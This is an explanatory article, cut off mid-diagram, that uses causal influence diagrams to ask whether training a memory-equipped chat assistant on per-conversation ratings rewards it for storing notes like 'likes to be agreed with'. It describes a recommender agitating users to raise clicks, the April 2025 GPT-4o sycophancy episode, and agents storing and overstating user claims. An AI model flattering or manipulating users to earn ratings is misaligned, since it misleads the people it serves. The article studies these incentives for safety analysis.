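# A worked causal influence diagram of a chat assistant with persistent user memory and per-conversation reward

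## The question and the tools for answering it

A chat assistant with persistent memory keeps information about a user after a conversation ends and reads some of it when the user comes back. Suppose that on Monday a user is annoyed by the assistant's criticism of a business plan, and the assistant stores the note "likes to be agreed with". On Friday the same user opens a new conversation. The assistant reads the note, agrees more readily than it otherwise would, and earns a high rating. The developer trains the assistant on such ratings, but each rating counts only towards what the assistant did in that conversation, so Friday's rating does not count towards anything the assistant did on Monday. Does this training give the assistant a reason to store the note?

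A conversation is one chat from opening message to end. Monday's chat is conversation 1 and Friday's is conversation 2. The memory store is the information about the user that is kept between conversations. Adding the note to it was a memory write, and placing the note in the model's context on Friday was a memory read, though products differ a good deal in how they do both. Per-conversation reward is a training signal that credits the assistant's behaviour in a conversation with the reward from only that conversation.

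Monday's output causes part of Friday's input. This is a causal channel, and it would exist even if the developer had never collected a rating. There is an incentive only if training also rewards the assistant for using the channel, which depends on which scores the developer credits to which behaviour. The note's benefit on Friday is therefore not enough to answer yes. Even without an incentive, the developer has to worry about notes that happen to do harm on Friday. An incentive adds the worry that training will actively favour whichever notes raise Friday's score, harmful or not.

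The tool for telling the two apart is the causal influence diagram. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems from their objective and environment. An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and environment together, so an analyst can identify it without looking inside the model. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that the analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

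### Nodes, arrows and policies

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows where following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for the quantities that the agent's training maximises, and no arrows leave them. Every other variable is a chance node (Everitt and colleagues say "structure node"). An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents a direct causal effect. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before it chooses. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and a node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by a directed path.

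*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a system recommends a daily calorie intake with the objective of user fitness. Fitness depends on calorie intake and physical activity. The system cannot measure activity directly, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has arrows from physical activity to step count and fitness, and from the calorie decision to fitness. An information link runs from step count to the calorie decision.

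The graph specifies only which variables affect which, so an analyst has to quantify those effects before calculating anything. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, each chance and utility node has a function that sets its value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term of its own. The decision node has no preset function because the agent supplies one, called a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

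### When one variable carries information about another

Influence flows only forwards along an arrow, but information flows both ways. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is evidence of wet ground (Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Incentives from a causal perspective*). To find out what an agent would gain from an observation, we therefore need a rule for when information can pass between two nodes, given what the agent already knows. That rule is d-separation, and a burglar alarm illustrates it. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm. If the alarm sounds, the security company calls the owner. An earthquake also leads to a report on the radio.

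- **Chain:** burglar → alarm → call. The call is evidence of a burglar. For an owner who already knows whether the alarm sounded, the call adds nothing, so knowing the middle node blocks the path.
- **Fork:** alarm ← earthquake → radio report. A radio report makes it more likely that the alarm sounded, since both have a common cause. Once the owner knows whether there was an earthquake, the report has nothing more to add about the alarm. Knowing the middle node blocks this path too.
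- **Collider:** burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Here the rule is reversed. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated until the owner learns that the alarm sounded, and then news of one bears on the other.

People find the collider odd. Suppose burglars and earthquakes each have a 1% chance on a given night, independently, and that either always triggers the alarm, which never sounds otherwise. Given the alarm, the chance of a burglar is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, the chance drops back to 1%, because the earthquake already explains the noise. Learning of the call would also open the path, since the call is a descendant of the alarm.

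A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in the set. Two nodes are d-separated given the set if it blocks every path between them, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated nodes are independent given the set whatever probabilities one assigns to the graph, but some assignments make d-connected nodes dependent.

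### Value of information and value of control

Value of information is the gain in attainable utility from observing a variable before deciding. Write $\mathcal{V}^*$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, $D$ for the decision and $X$ for the variable. Then $X$ has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\text{with the link } X \to D) > \mathcal{V}^*(\text{without it}).$$

The definition applies only to variables that are not descendants of $D$, because a link from a descendant back to $D$ would create a cycle. Under the graphical criterion, a diagram with one decision admits value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ is d-connected to some utility node downstream of $D$, given $D$ and the other variables the agent observes at $D$.

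In the calorie example, the step count passes the test because a fork at physical activity connects it to fitness. Suppose the system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which another program calculates from the step count alone. The estimate fails the test because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already receives. An information link that fails the test is nonrequisite, meaning that some optimal policy ignores it.

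Value of control is the gain in attainable utility if the agent could set a variable, whether or not it is able to. Formally, one lets the agent choose the function that determines $X$ along with its policy, and checks whether the best attainable result improves:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\text{agent also sets the function for } X) > \mathcal{V}^*(\text{agent sets only its policy}).$$

The diagram admits value of control for $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $X$ to a utility node after all nonrequisite information links are deleted. Physical activity meets this criterion. The tracker's firmware also meets it, through a path that includes the decision, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and the recommendation better informed. The walking-distance estimate again fails.

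The value of information and the value of control each have a size as well as a sign. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a game in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. A player who can neither see nor set the coin expects to earn 0.5. Seeing the coin before guessing raises this to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. Setting the coin to heads and guessing heads also earns 1, so the value of control is also 0.5.

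Value of control is too broad a criterion for the Monday question because it ignores what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if no move could bring that about.

### The control incentive

To answer the Monday question, we need a variable that affects the agent's utility and that the agent's decision can change. Everitt and colleagues call this concept an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ (where $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility), which is easier to understand from an example than from the symbols.

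Carey and colleagues imagine a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results directly, since students can rewatch the lecture, and also through attendance, since some students will stay at home. Suppose the lecture is offline. One can then ask what the test results would be if it stayed offline but attendance fell to the level it would have had with the lecture online. This combination could not occur in practice, but it isolates the part of the decision's effect that comes through attendance. Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture the same idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, there is a control incentive on $X$.

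In symbols, let $o$ stand for what the agent observes at the decision, and let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,].$$

The left-hand side is what the agent expects when it acts optimally. The right-hand side is the same except that $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. The 2021 paper does not state which $d$ is meant. In their 2020 version, Carey and colleagues specify that the condition need only hold for some alternative decision, in some situation that occurs with positive probability.

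The graphical criterion is that a single-decision causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. The path may also end at $X$, if $X$ is itself a utility node.

In outline, the proof first covers diagrams with a missing path. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, changing the decision does not change $X$. If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not change utility. In either case the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever the numbers. For the converse, suppose a path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The decision can be 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which yields a utility of 1. If $X$ instead had the value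 it takes under choice 0, utility would fall to 0, so at least one set of numbers produces the incentive.

This gives the distinction between channel and incentive an exact form. A directed path from the decision to $X$ is a channel. For an incentive, the path has to carry on from $X$ to a utility node that counts for that decision. In the Monday case the channel certainly exists, because the assistant's behaviour in conversation 1 changes what the model reads in conversation 2. What remains to be settled is whether any path continues from the note to a reward that training credits to Monday's behaviour. (The criterion as stated covers one decision at a time, and two conversations contain at least two.)

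Carey adds the concept of an impact incentive. An agent has one on a variable if every optimal policy shifts the variable from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the shift increases utility. This requires only that the variable and some utility node both be downstream of the decision in the graph; neither has to lie on a path to the other. So an assistant could lack a control incentive on its Friday notes and still change them predictably as a by-product of doing well on Monday.

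A question-answering system can be designed so that it never has both the ability to change the world and an incentive to do so. Suppose someone asks the system whether a company will go bankrupt, and its reward depends on being right. If investors read a prediction of bankruptcy, the prediction may bring it about. The diagram has a path from answer to world state to reward, and therefore admits a control incentive on the world state. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analysed a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong that uses a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer, so it can change the world, but the reward is 0 regardless. On tails, the system earns 1 or −1 once the truth is known, so it would gain from a convenient change in the world, but its answer can't cause one because nobody reads it. Neither case's diagram has a complete path from answer through world state to reward.

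### The content recommender

The main worked example in *Agent Incentives* is similar enough to the memory case to follow in full. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, not to use polarising posts to change the user so that their clicks are easier to predict.

The user has original opinions. The algorithm observes a model of these and then picks the posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions, which, along with the posts, determine the clicks. The table applies the three criteria to this graph.

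| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| Model of those opinions | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| Influenced user opinions | undefined (downstream of the decision) | admitted | admitted |
| Clicks | undefined (downstream of the decision) | admitted | admitted |

The algorithm might do better if it could alter the user's original opinions, but these were formed before the decision, and no path leads to them from it. The user's influenced opinions, however, are on the path from posts to clicks, so the graph admits a control incentive on them. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate.

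Their redesign changes only the objective. Instead of actual clicks, the algorithm is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility node. Posts can still affect the user's opinions as much as before, but those changes no longer alter the algorithm's score. The control incentive on predicted clicks remains, which the designers want because it keeps the algorithm choosing posts that suit the user.

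The paper notes that the prediction must concern the user as they were before the algorithm influenced them. If the developers fit the preference model to clicks from people whom earlier posts had already changed, the objective will again include the effect of changing them. As one precaution, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. In a later version of the example, Carey defines the target more strictly, as the clicks the user would give after viewing content that does not affect their preferences. Nobody can observe that quantity directly, since real users click according to their actual preferences. Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that infers it, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction. Carey also warns that such a redesign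 protects a variable only if the variable is robust to unintended influence, and leaves open the question of when that holds.

### Possible, present and strong

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one way of assigning numbers to the graph produces it. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

In an invented example, the recommender's political posts leave the user agitated and its apolitical posts leave the user calm. An agitated user clicks on political posts 60% of the time. A calm user clicks on political posts 50% of the time and apolitical posts 40% of the time. The best policy is therefore to show political posts, for a click rate of 60%. The definition compares this with the click rate when the user sees a political post but has the mood an apolitical post would have left, which is 50%. The rates differ by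 10 percentage points, so there is a control incentive on the user's opinions.

Next, suppose that political posts draw clicks 50% of the time whatever the user's mood. The graph's arrows allow mood to affect clicks, but with these numbers it doesn't, so there is no incentive. The algorithm still shows political posts, because they draw more clicks than apolitical ones (50% against 40%), and users still become agitated. That agitation is purely a side effect, and the redesign would not reduce it. If the click rate is instead 50.1% for agitated users and 50% for calm ones, the incentive technically exists under the definition, but it is worth only a thousandth of a click per post.

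In a third case, the redesign changes which posts the algorithm chooses. Suppose agitated users click on political posts 60% of the time, as in the first case, but calm users do so only 35% of the time. Under the original objective, political posts win by 0.6 to 0.4, but only because they agitate people. If the algorithm is instead rewarded for the predicted clicks of the calm user it started with, apolitical posts win by 0.4 to 0.35. The graph is the same in all of these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues state that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

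According to Carey, it is still an open question how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. The answer is known for d-separation, where almost every choice of parameters makes d-connected variables dependent. It seems plausible that something similar holds for control incentives, but Carey leaves the proof to others. Even such a result can mislead when a designer has chosen the parameters deliberately. For example, when the coin-flipping question-answerer is drawn as a single diagram with the coin as a node, a path runs from answer through world state to reward, so the criterion admits a control incentive on the world state. But there is no such incentive, because on any given flip either the link from answer to world state or the link from world state to reward is inactive. Everitt and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, since causal diagrams cannot easily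 express causal relationships that change from one situation to another.

The most useful finding for a developer would be that a path is missing, so the one-sidedness is less of a handicap than it sounds. But that finding depends on the arrows being right, and an arrow the analyst forgot can hide an incentive completely. Everitt and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that many of the arrows follow directly from how the developers built the agent and its objective. For an assistant with memory, the design choices that matter are what the model reads at the start of a conversation, what writes to the memory store and when, and which score training attaches to which reply.

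## What a deployed assistant reads, writes and is scored on

In the Monday example, the assistant writes the note itself during the chat and reads it in the next one. Not all products work this way, and some have switched arrangements. If the model that talks to the user also writes the note, the note is part of the model's decision in the diagram. If a separate program writes it, the model can influence the note only through what it says in the chat.

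### Two ways ChatGPT has written memories

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or it could pick up details unprompted. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the user later wants help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

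Each write added an item to a list of "saved memories". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of the feature's development, ChatGPT wrote items only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. From September 2024, ChatGPT also notified the user when it updated its memory. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that items stay until the user deletes them, so they can go out of date. In September, the list might still describe the July trip as upcoming.

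In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism, which it calls dreaming. A background process goes through the user's chat history without being asked and combines details from many conversations into a body of remembered information. At first dreaming supplemented the saved memories, and OpenAI says it was not good enough to work alone. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 4 June, in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, that OpenAI had since rebuilt it. Some users can still switch back to the older list of saved memories, so both designs remain in use.

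Dreaming also revises what it has already stored. Once the Singapore trip is over, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The memory store can therefore change between two conversations even if the user and the chat model do nothing.

Under the 2024 design, the chat model would have written "likes to be agreed with" during Monday's conversation. Under dreaming, the background process would write it after reading the transcript, and the chat model would contribute only its side of the conversation. The chat model could still make the note more likely, for example by telling the annoyed user "I'll be more supportive from now on, since you prefer that", which would give the background process an explicit statement to work from.

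### What ChatGPT reads and what the user can change

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late October 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user types in), files in the user's Library, and connected apps such as Gmail. The available sources vary by plan and region. Much of this material, such as an email from the user's bank, does not depend on the assistant's earlier behaviour.

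ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the response, so what it reads depends partly on what the user has just asked. It can also use memory to word a web search, for example by adding dietary preferences to a restaurant query.

Users can see some of this. Below a reply, ChatGPT may list sources that contributed to it, such as a past chat or an email. Users can also open and correct a memory summary. But OpenAI warns that the sources may not include every factor behind a reply and that the summary may omit details, so someone auditing the product from the user's side cannot reconstruct everything the assistant read from memory.

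To remove a saved memory fully from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. Deleting the chat alone does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off also leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on.

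### MemGPT: a model that edits its own memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, treated this window the way an operating system treats a computer's main memory, and let the model move text between the window and outside storage. The model does so through function calls, which are outputs that the surrounding software executes as commands. There are three tiers:

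- **Core memory**, which the paper calls working context, is a fixed-size block of text inside the context window. It holds key facts about the user and about the persona the assistant has adopted. Only function calls can change it.
- **Recall storage** is a database of all messages. A program called the queue manager adds each message automatically, and the model can search the database by function call.
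- **Archival storage** is a database for texts of any length. The model both writes to it and reads from it by function call.

When the context window is nearly full (for example, at 70%), the queue manager inserts a warning, and the model can save important information. When the window is full, the queue manager replaces a batch of messages (for example, half a window's worth) with a summary. The removed messages remain in recall storage.

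With this design, the model would write Monday's note by calling a function such as `core_memory_append`, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives as a typical example. On Friday, the model would have the note in its context without having to search for it. MemGPT can also run on a schedule with no user present, so the same model could rewrite the note on Wednesday.

Packer and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking questions that each referred back to one of five earlier conversations. GPT-4 with only a condensed summary of those conversations answered 32.1% of the questions correctly. With MemGPT, which gave it searchable access to the full history, it answered 92.5% correctly. GPT-4 is an old model, but both setups used it, so the gap reflects what it could read. In another test, the assistant had to open a new conversation in an engaging way, and the researchers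 found that storing information in core memory was key to doing this well. This is an example of the Monday-to-Friday channel, although they scored the openers by their similarity to facts about the user, not by users' ratings.

MemGPT's model follows written instructions on how to use its memory. Du calls this prompted self-control and distinguishes it from fixed rules, such as summarising every few messages, and from learned control, where training rewards the memory operations themselves. Du's example of learned control is *Agentic Memory*, a 2026 system by Yu and colleagues that trains a model with reinforcement learning to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. In such a system, the reward directly shapes the model's decisions to write to memory.

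In Du's general model of agent memory, the new content of the store depends on the old content, on what the agent received and did, and on feedback from the environment. It can also depend on "any reward-like signal". An assistant could therefore record that the user gave a thumbs-down to criticism. That rating would then affect the next conversation through memory, whether or not the developer used it in training.

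### Claude and Gemini

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has moved in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. Its memory used to rely on a summary of the user's chats, updated in the background every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would instead add topics to memory during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the very next conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats through tool calls that the user can see.

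Before this switch, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary, according to Anthropic's August 2026 help page. Since the switch, the memory entries remain, and the user has to delete them separately. The same memory is available in Cowork, where users give Claude longer tasks, so what Claude writes in a chat can affect work that isn't a conversation.

Anthropic also restricts what Claude may write to memory. Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless users allow it. It never stores some other information, including government ID numbers and criminal history. These rules would probably allow Monday's note, since Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences among the things Claude remembers.

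Google's assistant, Gemini, uses past chats to generate what the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights". Users can also ask it to remember details. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, November 2026) describes a new page where users can edit or delete what Gemini remembers and check the history of changes. That history could help an auditor find when a particular note appeared. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account outside the US.

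### Modes that cut one half of the channel

Monday's conversation can affect Friday's through memory only if the assistant writes to memory on Monday and reads from it on Friday. Several products let the user turn off writing, reading or both.

| Mode | Reads memory? | Writes memory? | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | If the user chooses this at the start | No | If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one that memory can use |
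| ChatGPT locked chat | Yes | Not from messages sent while locked | After a permanent unlock, memory may use the whole chat |
| ChatGPT project-only memory | Only from the same project | Only for the same project | |
| Claude with memory off for one chat | No | No | Claude can still find the chat when searching from another one |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No | |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence off for one chat | No | Yes | |

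Locked chats let users hide conversations from anyone else who picks up the device. Android Authority, which found descriptions of the feature in the app's code before its launch, reported that opening a locked chat takes a PIN or fingerprint. Personal Intelligence is Google's name for personalisation based on past chats, instructions and connected apps. Google notes that switching it off for one chat does not stop Gemini from using that chat to personalise others.

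ChatGPT's temporary chats used to neither read memory nor write to it. They can now read it, so a temporary chat has a different graph in 2026 than it did in 2024. Claude's project memory has also changed. In August 2026, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate. By late November, chats outside a project could use what Claude had learned inside it, unless the user turned this off.

One conversation can affect a later one even if the assistant writes nothing to memory, because the user remembers it. A temporary chat on Monday may raise or lower the user's trust in the assistant when they return on Friday. Switching memory off also doesn't always stop the product from using earlier context, because OpenAI reserves limited safety uses for rare, high-risk situations.

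### How developers score replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of scoring. OpenAI first trains a pretrained model to imitate ideal responses from humans or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

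These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights.

The unit of reward in this description is a response to a prompt. The prompt may include earlier messages from the same chat, but the description doesn't mention any reward that depends on what the user does in a later conversation. Taken at face value, this is per-conversation reward or something narrower. But the description is short and written for the general public, so OpenAI could have left out a longer-range signal without saying anything false.

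Before releasing a new model, OpenAI also runs A/B tests in which a small number of users try the candidate. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two responses users prefer, and "usage patterns". OpenAI does not define "usage patterns", which could include how often people return. The test results influence whether OpenAI releases the model but do not update its weights.

Google relies partly on human reviewers, who assess whether Gemini's responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which presumably makes it hard for a reviewer to tell that two chats came from the same user.

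If someone has turned off Gemini's activity history but sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats. A complaint in the evening may arrive with a conversation from that morning. Google says it uses this data to improve its services and machine-learning technologies, but it does not say that a complaint counts against replies in earlier conversations.

Memory can also enter the training data, since OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. At least some training has therefore targeted memory writes, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used ratings, examples or another method.

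### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its account of scoring because an update had gone wrong. Since May 2024, it had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It rolled out another on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

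The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

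Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. But its standard evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The company released it because of these positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a chat, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

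OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but added, "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". It gave no examples and did not explain how this happened. The model might have learned from a stored preference what kind of flattery would work on a particular user. Or an earlier sycophantic exchange might have left something in the memory store that influenced later replies. Either could happen even if training had not rewarded the model for using one conversation to influence later ones.

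The episode is good evidence that user ratings can push a model towards agreeing too much, though OpenAI could not say exactly how much the ratings contributed because it had made several changes at once. It is weak evidence for a cross-conversation control incentive. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up in the conversation where it occurs, so per-conversation reward is enough to explain the model's behaviour.

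### What the companies have not disclosed

The most important gap for the Monday question is that OpenAI has not explained how it turns a thumbs-up into a reward, including whether the rating applies to one reply, the whole conversation or anything earlier. It also has not said whether the prompts it uses in reinforcement learning include users' memories. If they do, training can teach the model to exploit a note such as "likes to be agreed with", even if the conversation that produced the note receives no reward.

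OpenAI does not say whether the dreaming process uses the same model as the chat, what objective it serves, or how soon after a conversation it runs. In its June 2026 account, OpenAI writes that a model is "rewarded" for using remembered facts correctly, but the passage describes an evaluation and does not establish that OpenAI trains on the result. It is also unclear whether a user's edits to the memory summary are used in training.

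The table lists the steps the diagram has to represent. "Reward" here means the score for the conversation in which a step takes place or, for a step between conversations, the score for the previous conversation.

| Step | Who performs it | When, relative to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a temporary, incognito or project chat | User | Before |
| Memory read in ChatGPT | ChatGPT; OpenAI does not name the component | Before the reply that it informs, and so before any rating of that reply |
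| Search of past chats in Claude | Model, by tool call | Before the reply that it informs |
| Saved memory in ChatGPT; topic in Claude | The assistant, sometimes at the user's request | During the conversation; can come before or after a rating |
| Dreaming in ChatGPT | Background process | After the messages it draws on; order relative to the rating not public |
| Older Claude summary | Background process | Within 24 hours; can come before or after a rating |
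| Core and archival writes in MemGPT | Model, by function call | During the conversation or at a scheduled time afterwards |
| Recall write in MemGPT | Queue manager | With every message, whatever the rating |
| Correcting or deleting a memory | User | At any time, including between one conversation's reward and the next |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | User | After the reply; can become part of the reward |
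| Reinforcement learning update | Developer's training process | After the reward; changes the model that later users receive |
| A/B test | Developer, using many users' ratings and behaviour | After the candidate's training and before its full release |

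## Drawing the diagram: one conversation, then two joined by memory

Those steps become the nodes and arrows of the diagram. A subscript marks the conversation, so $A_1$ stands for the assistant's replies on Monday, $A_2$ for those on Friday, and $A_t$ for those in conversation $t$. Each arrow should be based on a fact about how the products work or how people use them. Drawing an arrow is safer in doubtful cases because a missing one can hide an incentive.

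### One conversation

The user state, $H_t$, covers the user's beliefs, mood, trust and habits when the conversation begins. It shapes the opening message, $Q_t$, so we draw the arrow $H_t \to Q_t$. For example, a user still upset about Monday's criticism might open Friday's conversation with "be gentle with this one".

At the same moment, the memory store has content $M_t$, and the memory read, $C_t$, is the part of it that reaches the model's context. The arrow $M_t \to C_t$ is there because a product can retrieve only what it has stored. The arrow $Q_t \to C_t$ is there because ChatGPT looks for context relevant to the request, so a question about a business plan is more likely to retrieve Monday's note than a question about birthday cards is. MemGPT's core memory is in the context whatever the user asks, so the second arrow is unnecessary for that part of the read.

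The assistant's replies, $A_t$, are the decision, and the arrows $Q_t \to A_t$ and $C_t \to A_t$ are information links. $H_t$ and $M_t$ have no arrows into $A_t$ because the model receives what the user types and what the product retrieves, not the user's mood or the whole store.

The user's responses, $X_t$, depend on the replies, what the user has already said and the user's state, so $A_t$, $Q_t$ and $H_t$ all have arrows into $X_t$. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train tutoring and fitness assistants on simulated users. In their equations, both the user's responses and the rating similarly depend on a "user type" that the model cannot observe and that stays fixed for the whole conversation. $H_t$ is also fixed, because it is the user's state at the start of the conversation. Any change of mood during the conversation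 shows up in $X_t$ and in the user's state at the start of the next one.

Feedback, $F_t$, has arrows from $H_t$, $A_t$ and $X_t$. The arrow $X_t \to F_t$ covers cases such as a user who tries the assistant's code, reports that it crashes and then presses thumbs-down. The wording of the request has no direct arrow to feedback because the need behind the request is already part of $H_t$. The developer turns feedback into the number used in training, which gives $F_t \to R_t$.

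In the drawing, round brackets mark chance nodes, square brackets the decision and angle brackets the utility node.

```
          (M_1)
            |
            v
    .---->(C_1)-----.
    |               v
  (Q_1)---------->[A_1]
    ^ \           / |
    |  \         /  |
    |   v       v   |
    |     (X_1)     |
    |   ^       \   |
    |  /         \  |
    | /           v v
  (H_1)---------->(F_1)-----><R_1>
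```

### Joining Monday to Friday

The memory write, $W_1$, is the change made to the store during or after Monday's conversation. Whoever or whatever writes it works from the transcript, so $Q_1$, $A_1$ and $X_1$ have arrows into $W_1$. $M_1$ does too, because the writer may keep or revise an entry already in the store, such as "likes to be agreed with". The user's mood has no arrow into $W_1$ because the writer can't observe it directly. If a product also logged ratings in memory, the graph would need $F_1 \to W_1$ as well. Friday's store depends on the old content and the change, so the graph includes $M_1 \to M_2$ and $W_1 \to M_2$.

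*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this route from chat to note to later chat. The study ran sixteen models in two personal-agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation history and ask three neutral questions in a new chat, so only the agent's notes can carry the claim across. In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never correct and praises a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records the preference in its notes and, when later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

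Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of the runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. That comparison alone proves little, because a model may save claims it would have sided with anyway. But the researchers also intervened on the notes, using one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction against saving reduced reliance on the claim to the level seen in runs that had saved nothing. When the follow-up stayed in the same domain, editing the stored note cut the rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. These interventions are good evidence that the arrows from $W_1$ through $M_2$ and $C_2$ to $A_2$ are causal. The write should also have its own node because it often does more than copy. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

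The user remembers Monday too, so $H_1$, $A_1$ and $X_1$ have arrows into $H_2$. Some evidence comes from Meta's chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who arrive well disposed may both give more hearts and come back more often, which would support $H_1 \to H_2$ but not $A_1 \to H_2$. Still, the user probably remembers some of what the assistant said on Monday when they return on Friday.

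The next drawing shows all the joins and the whole of Friday. Monday's inner arrows are in the drawing above.

```
(M_1)---------------------------------->(M_2)
  |                                     ^ |
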